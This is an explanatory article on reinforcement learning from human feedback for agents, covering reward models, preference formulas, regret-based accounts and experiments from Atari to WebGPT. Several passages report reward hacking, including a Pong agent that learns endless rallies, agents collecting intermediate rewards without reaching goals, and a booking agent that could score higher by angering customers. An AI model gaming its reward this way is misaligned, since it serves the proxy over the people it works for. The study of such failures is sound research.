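# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Training Agents

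## What does it mean to train an agent from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an agent, a system that acts in an environment over a sequence of steps, when nobody can write a formula for success. People judge the agent's behaviour, usually by picking the better of two examples. A neural network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward that the agent is trained to increase. Researchers first made the method work at scale on simulated robots and video games. It became famous through chatbots, and developers now also apply it to language models that use tools such as browsers and booking systems.

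A backflip is a typical goal for the method. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes it as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". Anybody can see whether a simulated robot has done one, but defining a good backflip in terms of joint angles and speeds is hard. An assistant that books a trip poses the same problem with more at stake. The traveller can see from an itinerary that the 5 a.m. departure saves a little money but ruins the day. Few travellers could state in advance how much money they would give up for more sleep on every trip they might take.

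### States, actions and reward

For the robot, the environment is a physics simulator. The state is the environment's complete condition at one moment, including every joint angle and velocity. The observation is the part of the state the agent receives, which may be nearly all of it in a simulator but much less for a real robot with one camera. The agent sends back an action, here a turning force for each joint, and the simulator moves forward a fraction of a second and returns a new observation. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each situation, and in modern work it is a neural network. A trajectory, or run, is the full record of observations and actions from start to end, and a segment is a short stretch of a trajectory.

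In ordinary reinforcement learning the environment also returns a number at each step, the reward. The return is the total over the run:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy to increase its average return. The policy with the highest return often passes up immediate reward. For example, a robot has to crouch before it can jump, and crouching may earn nothing by itself.

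The same terms apply, a little loosely, to a language model that calls tools, such as one that books flights. The observation is the text the model can read: the user's request, the model's own earlier messages and whatever the tools returned. The state also includes facts the model cannot see, such as the number of seats left on a flight. Calling the airline's search function and asking the user a question are both actions. The run lasts from the user's request to the final confirmation.

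### Tokens, turns and runs

A single action is less clearly defined for a language model than for a robot, because the model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Suppose the booking takes 30 turns of 200 tokens each, where a turn is one message or tool call followed by a reply from the user or the environment. There are three reasonable ways to count the agent's decisions.

| Level | One action is | What follows it | Actions in the example |
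|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a word or piece of a word | the text grows by that token | 6,000 |
| Turn | a whole message or tool call | the user or a tool replies | 30 |
| Run | everything from request to confirmation | the task ends | 1 |

The mathematics links the levels. The probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probability of a run is a longer product, over all the turns:

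P(run) = ∏ π(turn | history) × P(reply | history, turn)

The policy controls only the π terms. The other factor determines whether the cheap fare is still available when the agent tries to buy it.

Work on language models has mixed these levels freely. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) treated every token as a time step but gave a reward only for the finished summary. It set γ to 1, so the final reward counted in full towards every token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described its set-up as a "bandit environment", in which the model receives a prompt, writes a response and gets a reward, and the episode ends. This simplification loses little for a single chat reply, because no new information arrives between the first token and the last. Much of the trouble with long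 tasks arises because new information does arrive after every turn, as in the 30-turn booking, where one score at the end has to cover both a careless search on turn 4 and a clever recovery on turn 20.

### The loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the modern form of the method as three processes that run at the same time and feed one another:

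1. The agent acts. Its policy produces trajectories, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to increase the sum of predicted rewards.
2. People compare. A person watches two segments, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie, or declares the pair impossible to compare.
3. A reward model learns. This network takes in an observation and an action and outputs a number, and training adjusts it until the segments that people preferred tend to have the higher totals.

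The first process then uses the reward model's outputs as its reward. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) stress in *Learning through human feedback* that this design separates learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it.

A reward model is placed between the person and the agent because deep reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to watch. In the backflip case, OpenAI reports that a person answered about 900 comparisons in less than an hour while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The reward model supplied rewards for everything the person didn't see. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds the practical benefit that developers can test a reward model by itself before they train anything on it.

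The drawback is that the agent trains on a prediction of human judgement, which may be poor in situations that no person has looked at. Christiano and colleagues therefore kept collecting comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed. Researchers training language models usually collect new comparisons less often. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to human labellers and retraining. Ouyang and colleagues collected most of their comparisons on outputs from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

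### Why not write the reward, or show the agent what to do?

Writing the reward by hand is possible for a backflip. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours on it and arrived at this, in slightly tidied form:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint power + 0.05 × backward speed)

The robot did flip. OpenAI found the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from comparisons. This is one task, judged by eye, by people who had built the competing method and who gave the feedback themselves, so it is weak evidence about which approach is better in general. It does show the difficulty nicely, though. Nothing in the idea of a backflip says that height should count for 0.3 and backward speed for 0.05, and a trip-booking reward would need many more such numbers. When the numbers are off, the agent maximises them anyway. Kaufmann and colleagues cite agents that collected intermediate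 rewards without ever reaching the goal. (A learned reward can also be wrong, and agents exploit its errors too.)

The other alternative is imitation, in which a person performs the task and training makes the policy more likely to do what the person did. Imitation fails when no person can perform the task. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. A related approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from the demonstrations, but it also needs good demonstrations, and very different rewards can explain the same behaviour.

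People can write summaries, so the objection to imitation has to be different for text. Stiennon and colleagues point out that training on human-written text penalises an unusual synonym and an invented fact in the same way, as departures from the text. It also teaches the model to reproduce bad examples along with good ones. In their experiments, labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%.

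That is a big gap, but it needs two qualifications. First, labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the feedback-trained models learned to write them. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's own account of the project, reports that controlling for length lowered a larger feedback-trained model's score from 70% to 65%. Second, according to the same account, the team never tried spending a similar budget on high-quality demonstrations, which would be the most useful comparison.

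In practice, developers of chat models use both. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, a large language model trained to predict internet text, and trained it further on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. They then collected rankings of model outputs on 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. It used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that limits how much the policy gains from a large change in one update.

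### From Tetris to tools

Training agents from human feedback predates deep learning's success with it. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), people watched a program play Tetris and sent it signals of approval or disapproval. By its third game, the program cleared more than 50 lines on average. The agent learned to predict the trainer's signal for each possible action and chose the action with the highest prediction. It did not add up future rewards. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) explains that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before giving feedback. This nearly removes the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which of many decisions caused a good or bad outcome. However, the method is demanding for the trainer, and Knox and Stone observed that a person cannot label each action individually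 when the agent takes several per second.

Researchers next turned to rankings. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), a robot demonstrates a candidate policy, an expert ranks it against others, and the robot uses the ranking to construct a better candidate. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag developed the approach in *APRIL* (2012) with robot swarms in mind, where the expert knows what the swarm should do but can neither demonstrate it nor specify the reward for each robot. On two small test problems, a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy. However, the expert had to judge whole trajectories. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli reduced this work in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012) by asking the expert to compare pairs of short runs, typically ten steps long, from the same starting state. Their "expert" was a program that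 compared each run with a policy the researchers had designed, so the experiments did not show how well real people would do.

Christiano and colleagues applied these ideas to deep networks in 2017, using feedback from real people and without the hand-coded features that the earlier systems relied on. People compared short segments rather than whole runs, which the team estimated let them gather about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group for less than ten times the human effort. They still called the method preference-based reinforcement learning. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the name RLHF came into use later, with the work on language models.

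That work began with *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which trained pretrained language models on a reward learned from human choices between texts. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones, but not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues produced better summaries by using larger models and supervising labellers more closely. By 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had extended the method from summaries to general instructions. Their labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year.

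The many-step problem went away when researchers moved from training robots to training models that summarize text. Christiano's robots acted hundreds of times between one fall and the next, whereas a summary is a single reply and the labeller sees all of it. The problem returned once developers gave language models tools, and a person takes far longer to read a run by such a model than to watch a two-second clip.

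### Kinds of feedback

Outcome feedback judges the finished run, as when the traveller looks at the tickets and is pleased or annoyed. Process feedback judges individual steps, as when a reviewer marks that the agent paid before checking the cancellation terms, even though the trip went fine. Process feedback locates the mistake, but it takes many more judgements, and the judge has to recognise a good step without knowing how things will turn out. TAMER's button presses were process feedback. Christiano's segments fall in between, since the person judges a stretch of behaviour as a whole and rarely sees how the run ends. Whether feedback counts as outcome or process also depends on what we treat as the whole task. A rating of one chat reply is outcome feedback if the reply is the whole task and process feedback if it is one turn of a longer one.

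Feedback also comes from different sources. Most of the classic results used feedback from paid labellers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time and mostly had to guess what the person who wrote a prompt had wanted. They acknowledge that their models follow the preferences of these labellers and of the researchers who instructed them, which are narrower than human values.

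AI feedback replaces the human labeller with a language model that compares outputs against written criteria. Each judgement costs much less, and people still choose the criteria, but the judging model's mistakes also affect the reward.

Implicit user feedback comes from what people do as they use a system. Search engines have long used clicks to learn how to rank results, as Stiennon and colleagues mention, and an assistant's developer could learn from edits, repeated requests and cancelled bookings. These signals are plentiful and come from the actual user, unlike paid labels, but they are hard to interpret. A traveller who cancels ten minutes after booking may have disliked the itinerary, or their meeting may have been rescheduled.

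## How do human comparisons become a reward?

A person comparing two clips only says which one they prefer, but the agent needs a numerical reward at every step. Researchers therefore choose a formula that uses the rewards in each clip to calculate how likely a person is to prefer one to the other. They then train the reward model so that the formula predicts the answers people gave.

### From two sums to a probability

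Write r̂(o, a) for the reward model's output for one observation and one action. A segment's score is the sum of these outputs over its k steps:

S = r̂(o₁, a₁) + r̂(o₂, a₂) + … + r̂(oₖ, aₖ)

The formula comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength w, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength, w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)). Scores can be negative and strengths cannot, so Christiano and colleagues set w = exp(S). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(S(A)) leaves only the difference between the scores:

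P(A preferred to B) = exp(S(A)) / (exp(S(A)) + exp(S(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S(A) − S(B))))

The last expression is the logistic function of S(A) − S(B), written σ(S(A) − S(B)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, which approaches 100% as S(A) − S(B) grows. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly predicts who wins.

Suppose segment A has three steps with rewards of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and segment B has three steps with rewards of 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. The rewards sum to 1.2 for A and 0.2 for B. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A.

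Training then needs a measure of how badly the predictions fit the answers. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss, added up over all comparisons:

loss = −Σ [μ(A) ln P(A preferred) + μ(B) ln P(B preferred)]

Here μ records the person's answer. If they picked A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0, and if they called it a tie, both are 0.5. Christiano and colleagues dropped pairs that the person could not compare. They also assumed that one answer in ten is random, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. This changes the prediction in the example to 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 71%.

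| The person's answer | Loss at 73% | Loss at 71%, with one answer in ten random |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| B is better | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| Tie | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The adjustment makes little difference here, but a large one when the scores are far apart. If A leads by 10 points and someone picks B by mistake, the plain formula gives a loss of 10. The adjusted formula never puts the chance of choosing A above 95%, so it gives a loss of 3, and the mistake does far less damage to the reward model.

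The loss also determines how each answer changes the rewards. In the plain formula, the loss changes with S(A) at a rate of P(A preferred) − μ(A). This rate is −0.27 if the person picked A and +0.73 if the person picked B, so the surprising answer has almost three times as strong an effect on S(A). Since S(A) is a plain sum, the effect is the same on the reward for each of A's three steps. A single comparison doesn't show which step the person liked, so the reward model can only learn this from many comparisons with different combinations of steps.

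### Fitting the formula to real answers

Christiano and colleagues found that people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring each one, for example from 1 to 10. Comparisons can also be easier to learn from even when the scores contain no human error. The team tested this with a program that supplied either comparisons or each clip's exact total reward. On the simulated robots, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely that the totals were hard to predict. On Atari games, where the team had limited the rewards to a narrow range, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

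Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. The team therefore picked the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

They trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, in which some appeared twice and others not at all. They put the three models' outputs on a common scale and averaged them to get the agent's reward. They also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show people. For every pair that a person saw, the program drew about ten candidates, and it kept those on which the models disagreed most. If the models' estimates of the chance that a person prefers clip A are 90%, 50% and 15%, a person's answer should help resolve the disagreement, but it will probably add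 little if all three estimates are near 73%.

In some tasks, this method did worse than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how much each answer would improve the reward model. Models may disagree about a pair because the clips are confusing, in which case the person's answer won't be very informative.

Finally, they normalised the reward model's output to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread. They could do this because the comparisons don't determine the reward's level or scale.

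### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding the same constant c to the reward at every step raises the total reward of any k-step segment by k × c. The difference between two such segments stays the same, and so does the predicted preference between them. Comparisons between segments of equal length therefore cannot determine c.

Adding a constant to every step's reward does no harm if every run lasts equally long, but it can reverse the goal if the agent's behaviour affects when the run ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a grid in which each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there quickly. Adding 2 to every step's reward fits the comparisons equally well, but the agent then receives +1 for each step it stays away, so the best policy is never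 to arrive.

Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing runs of variable length, though their stated reason was that the moment a run ends gives the agent clues about the task. Another remedy is to keep counting steps after a run ends, with their reward fixed at zero. A segment that finishes early then gains less from the constant than one that continues, so the constant no longer cancels. This matters for tool-using agents because their tasks nearly always vary in length.

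The scale is also open. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, include a number β for how sure the rater is:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (S(A) − S(B)))

At β = 0 the rater picks at random, and as β grows the rater almost always picks the option with the higher score. A sure rater with small rewards gives the same answers as an unsure rater with large ones. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, so the scale of the rewards matters only when a developer weighs them against something else, such as a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

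Comparisons may also fail to determine how a segment's reward is divided among its steps, as *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Suppose that in every clip people see, the robot crouches and then jumps. Giving 1 to the jump, 1 to the crouch, or a half to each fits their answers equally well, but rewarding only the crouch could produce a robot that keeps crouching and never jumps. The paper addresses this by asking people for the reasons behind each choice and training the reward model to predict those reasons too.

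Perfectly consistent raters can make it harder to infer a reward from comparisons. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking, but it would not be if the win were only 9. A rater who always picks the better outcome ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing in both cases, so the comparisons can't be used to tell whether to gamble. If the rater sometimes errs, and errs more often when two outcomes are close in value, the error rates indicate how far apart the outcomes are.

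### One score for a whole response

Training for language models usually keeps the formula and drops the sum, because the whole response counts as one action, as Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) set out in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*. The reward model scores each response to the prompt x with a single number:

P(response A preferred to B) = σ(r̂(x, A) − r̂(x, B))

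The undetermined constant can now differ from prompt to prompt. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the reward model can add any amount that depends only on the prompt without changing its predictions. For example, it might add 3 points to every reply to an angry customer and nothing to replies to a calm one.

This is harmless for single replies because the model can't choose its prompts, but in a longer exchange its replies can influence later prompts. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that the extra term no longer cancels once one step leads to another. A booking agent trained to maximise its total score over 30 turns could then increase that total by making its customers angry.

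Developers of chat models have mostly avoided this by never adding scores across turns. They train the model to maximise the score of each reply separately, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of zero between turns, whatever discount factor they use between tokens. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, call this an unexplained decision, since conversations have consequences beyond the next reply. The comparisons can't be used to choose a discount factor either when each segment is one step long, because the segment's score is then the same under every discount factor.

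The other option is to compare whole runs, as Agnihotri and colleagues do. They argue that a user's satisfaction with a language model often emerges only after several exchanges. If both runs begin with the same request, any amount that depends only on the request cancels out again.

### Reward models for tool use

A reward model for chat may judge tool calls poorly, since one wrong date can spoil an otherwise polished reply. In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) built ToolRM, a reward model for tool calls. This language model reads the conversation so far and two candidate replies, writes a critique of each, and then names the better one.

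Its training pairs came from rules instead of people. The team cut recorded tool-use conversations from seven public datasets into single replies and had five language models write alternatives to each. A program then compared every alternative with the recorded reply. An alternative with the wrong number of tool calls or a duplicated call scored zero. Otherwise the score depended on how many arguments matched. If the recorded call searches for a flight with an origin, a destination, a date and a cabin class, a call that gets only the date wrong scores 0.75. In each pair, the reply with the higher score became the "preferred" one.

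Li and colleagues assembled 30,000 such pairs and trained ToolRM by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for naming the preferred reply and 0 otherwise. They swapped the order of the replies in half the pairs so that the model couldn't succeed by favouring the first or second reply. Training raised the accuracy of small Qwen3 models by up to 14.28%, which put them ahead of two much larger models, Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3.

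The team first had the model score one reply at a time. The model learned to imitate the spread of scores in the training data rather than to analyse the replies, and it did poorly on unfamiliar tasks. Having it compare replies instead reduced the problem, similar to the 2017 result.

However, ToolRM's preferences are only as good as the recorded replies. If the recorded reply is a search, a candidate that sensibly asks the traveller which airport they meant gets no credit. ToolRM also scores one reply at a time, so it doesn't directly score the whole run.

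*ToolRM* (2025) presents another reward model with the same name, which classifies tool calls as good or bad without writing a critique. Using it to pick among several sampled answers improved results on tool-calling benchmarks by up to 25%. The reward model in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) writes a critique, covering faults such as repeated calls, invented filenames and trusting a tool's results without checking them, and then gives a single score from 0 to 1 for the agent's reasoning and tool use. A score is easier to use as a reward than a choice between two replies, but Li and colleagues' failed attempt is a reason to check that such scores are meaningful on new tasks.

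### Do people really compare summed reward?

In the 2017 formula, a person's choice depends only on the reward collected inside each clip. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors instructions to match: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." For Atari, they added that it didn't matter how the agent had got into its situation.

Knox and colleagues argued in 2022 that people don't judge clips by their summed reward. For example, one clip might show a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because the scrape is the only thing penalized within the clips, but most people would surely prefer the driving in the second.

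Their alternative is that people judge how far each action fell short of the best one available, a quantity they call regret. Let V\*(s) be the highest return an agent could expect from state s, and let Q\*(s, a) be the return it could expect if it took action a and then acted perfectly. Then:

regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)], added over the steps of the segment

P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A))

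In the earlier grid, each step has a reward of −1. Suppose the agent takes two steps towards the goal in segment A and two steps away from it in segment B. Both sums are −2, so the summed-reward formula gives each segment a 50% chance of being preferred. But each step in B has a regret of 2, because it wastes a move and adds another to the journey back, so B's total regret is 4. A's regret is zero, so the regret formula gives A a 98% chance of being preferred.

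To test the two accounts, Knox and colleagues recruited people online to judge clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, while road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the total by small amounts. Participants learned these values and drove the van themselves before judging 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

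The regret formula predicted the answers with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Even among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to favour the segment that left the van in a better position relative to its start. With small sets of answers, the regret formula led to near-optimal driving more often than summed reward did. With large sets, both formulas led to near-optimal driving. However, the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons only to help the summed-reward formula, which did worse than random driving without it.

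This is good evidence against summed reward but weaker evidence that regret is the right description. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to a probability of only about 57% for the observed answer, although part of that loss is unavoidable because a tie can never score below 0.69. The task was also a small game whose true rewards the participants had just learned.

Later experiments also support regret, but they suggest that researchers can shift people's answers towards summed reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which some people learned to compare summed reward in the delivery game and then judged a different game. The teaching had an effect, but untrained people's answers still fitted regret better than the trained group's answers fitted summed reward. In another experiment, the researchers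 replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and answers moved slightly but measurably towards summed reward. These groups had only nine or ten people each, but the result suggests that how people compare clips depends partly on what researchers ask them, so the 2017 instructions may have made the 2017 formula more accurate.

In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot clips with each clip's total reward displayed above it. In some comparisons, most of them chose the clip with the lower total because the movement in the higher-scoring one looked clumsy. The volunteers may have valued something that the programmed reward left out, so the result doesn't favour regret in particular.

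### What the judge has to know

Regret requires that the person can recognise the best action. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) object in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that people often want AI for the very decisions they can't make well themselves. In their example, a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure on the right. A person who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around prefers to see the robot move left, off the edge. A reward model fitted as if this preference were expert judgement will assign value to the left edge itself.

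Marklund and Van Roy propose that people compare "bootstrapped return", which is the reward inside the clip plus whatever the person expects to follow. Training then fits one function for reward and another for expectations, and the mistaken belief about the edge ends up in the expectations. They prove that under certain assumptions this recovers the person's goals even when their beliefs are wrong, and they confirm it in simulations. They did not test how well the formula predicts real people's choices. *SP3O* (2026) also looks for a compromise between summed reward and regret that requires less knowledge from the judge.

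| Account | What the person compares | What the account takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | reward collected within the segment | nothing outside the segment affects the choice |
| Regret | how far each action fell short of the best one | the person can recognise the best action |
| Bootstrapped return | reward within the segment plus expected later reward | the person has expectations, which may be wrong |

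The same issue arises with language models. A traveller shown five turns from the middle of a booking may prefer an agent that is still comparing fares over one that has already paid for a hotel, because paying before checking the flights is risky. Kim and colleagues argue that people also judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue. They rely on older work in psychology for this claim. Their regret-based training method improved results on mathematical reasoning benchmarks and human preference datasets.

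In 2023, Knox and colleagues offered an explanation for why agents trained with the summed-reward formula have done so well even though it describes people so poorly. When people answer according to regret but the developer fits summed reward, the "reward" the network learns approximates the advantage, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s). The best action in each state then earns 0 and every other action earns less than 0. An agent that maximises this "reward" still chooses the best actions, and it may learn faster because each step's reward already reflects the long-term consequences.

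The argument depends on the best action earning exactly 0, which a learned approximation doesn't guarantee. If the errors let an agent earn a positive total by looping through the same states, it will loop forever. If every loop has a negative total, it will try to end the episode, even when continuing would be better. Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 simulated training runs. Treating the advantage as a reward changed performance in 75 of them, and in 73 of those 75 the change was in the direction they had predicted.

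For single chat replies, it makes no practical difference whether human preferences are interpreted as reflecting summed reward or regret, since the same code trains the same model either way. The choice starts to matter when developers add up scores over many turns. They can avoid the dispute by comparing complete runs from the same starting point. In a deterministic environment, both interpretations then give the same prediction, because nothing remains to happen after the runs end. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses complete runs for this reason, although they make it somewhat harder to tell which steps deserve credit.

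## What did the first agents trained this way learn?

The first tests used tasks that already had a reward. Christiano and colleagues hid the reward from the agent, trained the agent on people's comparisons of one- to two-second clips, and then used the hidden reward to score its behaviour. As baselines, they trained one kind of agent in the ordinary way on the true reward, and another on the answers of a "synthetic judge", a program that always picked the clip with more true reward. If the synthetic judge's agent scored lower than the ordinary one, then learning from comparisons reduced performance even without human error. If an agent trained by people scored lower still, the likely cause was the people's answers.

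### Simulated robots

The team used eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In five, a robot had to travel to the right: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a swimmer, a half-cheetah and a four-legged ant. The other three were moving an arm to a target, balancing a pole and balancing a double pole. Contractors read a sentence or two about each task and spent three to five seconds on each comparison, so 700 comparisons took less than an hour.

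With 700 labels, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in all eight tasks, although its results varied more. With 1,400 labels from the synthetic judge, it did slightly better than training on the true reward, even though the true reward also supplied the score. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the learned reward was easier to learn from. A reward model tends to give positive rewards to whatever usually comes before success, so the agent is rewarded for a promising start as well as for the result. Researchers call this reward shaping.

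Human labels were usually between half as useful and just as useful as synthetic ones, except on the ant task, where they were clearly better. The contractors had instructions to prefer an ant that was standing upright and to use speed only as a tie-breaker. The true reward also contained a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. The instructions therefore explain part of the ant result, so that result doesn't prove that human judgment captures more than a formula does.

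The results from human feedback are also weaker evidence than the others. Each comes from a single training run, while the results they are compared with are averages of five runs, and one of the researchers gave the feedback for two of the eight tasks.

### Atari games

Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, for which the team raised the number of human comparisons to 5,500. They blacked out the score, which would have revealed the reward, and asked contractors to play each game for five minutes before making comparisons.

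| Game | Result compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | equal or close with 3,300 synthetic labels |
| Seaquest, Qbert | close in the end with synthetic labels, but slower; with human labels, the Qbert agent never beat the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | never equal with synthetic labels, but much improved over training |
| Enduro | better with human labels; hard to learn with synthetic ones |

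In most games, agents trained on human labels did about as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. Often they did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. The team suggested that human labels may have been less effective because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with others working on the same run, or worked uneven hours, which concentrated the labels around a few stages of training.

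The agent may have failed at Qbert, in which the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, because a clip of under two seconds is hard to make sense of. In Enduro, a racing game that rewards overtaking, human feedback worked better than the true reward. An agent pressing buttons at random almost never overtakes anyone, so the true reward gives it little to learn from, but the contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. This seems similar to the later finding that people judge where a clip is heading as well as what happens in it, and here the habit helped. The agent still only matched DQN, a different learning algorithm that could already handle this exploration problem using the true reward.

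People saw at most about half of one percent of the agent's play in an Atari training run. Each comparison showed them two clips of 25 time steps, so 5,500 comparisons covered at most 275,000 of the run's 50 million steps.

### Behaviours without a reward

The team also taught three behaviours that had no reward. The hopper learned to do the backflip, land upright and repeat it. With 800 comparisons, the half-cheetah learned to move forward on one leg in under an hour. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. It did this for much of each run but had trouble when the background scenery changed.

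These results are demonstrations, since there was no true reward to score them against. The researchers themselves gave the feedback for all three behaviours, although DeepMind's announcement of the work (2017) listed backflips among the things a non-expert could teach the system.

Five thousand labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for one Atari agent cost about $25. Because this was already nearly as much as the labeling cost, they concluded that there was little left to gain from needing fewer labels. This held for two-second clips, but not for later tasks that a person needs minutes to judge.

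### Which parts mattered

The team then removed parts of the method one at a time, using synthetic labels to rule out human error. In the most informative test, they collected every comparison at the start of training and never updated the reward model afterward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

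The reward model had learned only part of the goal. In early clips the agent plays like a beginner, so the clips probably show many missed balls and very few winning shots. A model fitted to them can't be relied on to judge skilled play accurately, even though the agent becomes more skilled as it trains. This is an early case of what researchers now call reward hacking, and the team addressed it by collecting human comparisons throughout training. For the robots, they gathered a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained policy and the rest at a gradually falling rate. For Atari, they also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that recent behaviour counted for more.

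On the robot tasks, reward models fitted to comparisons of single frames did much worse than those fitted to comparisons of 1.5-second clips. The team would have needed many more single-frame comparisons to get the same results. In Atari, longer clips were often easier to judge because they gave more context.

### An agent that browses the web

Four years later, OpenAI applied the method to an agent whose work took far longer to judge. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. At each step the model received the question, the text of the current page and a summary of its past actions, then wrote a command, for example to search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. After at most 100 actions it wrote an answer supported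 by the passages it had quoted.

A pretrained language model doesn't know these commands, so contractors first recorded about 6,000 demonstrations for it to imitate. They then made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, checking whether each claim was common knowledge or supported by a reliable reference. They didn't have to research the questions themselves, but a comparison still took about ten minutes, roughly 150 times as long as comparing a pair of the 2017 clips. At that rate, the full set took about 3,600 hours. The contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time.

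The contractors compared finished answers and their references, and didn't grade the individual searches and clicks. Nakano and colleagues fitted a reward model to these judgements and tried two ways of using it:

- Reinforcement learning with PPO. The reward model scored the answer at the end of each run, and training adjusted the browsing and the writing to raise that score.
- Best-of-64 sampling. The imitation-trained model answered each question 64 times, browsing afresh each time, and the reward model picked the answer with the highest score. This required no further training.

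Labellers preferred the PPO model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time, and preferred best-of-64 answers to the imitation model's 68% of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, those are leads of 0.32 and 0.75 points, so picking from 64 samples gained more than twice as much as reinforcement learning did. Combining the two methods was hardly better than sampling alone.

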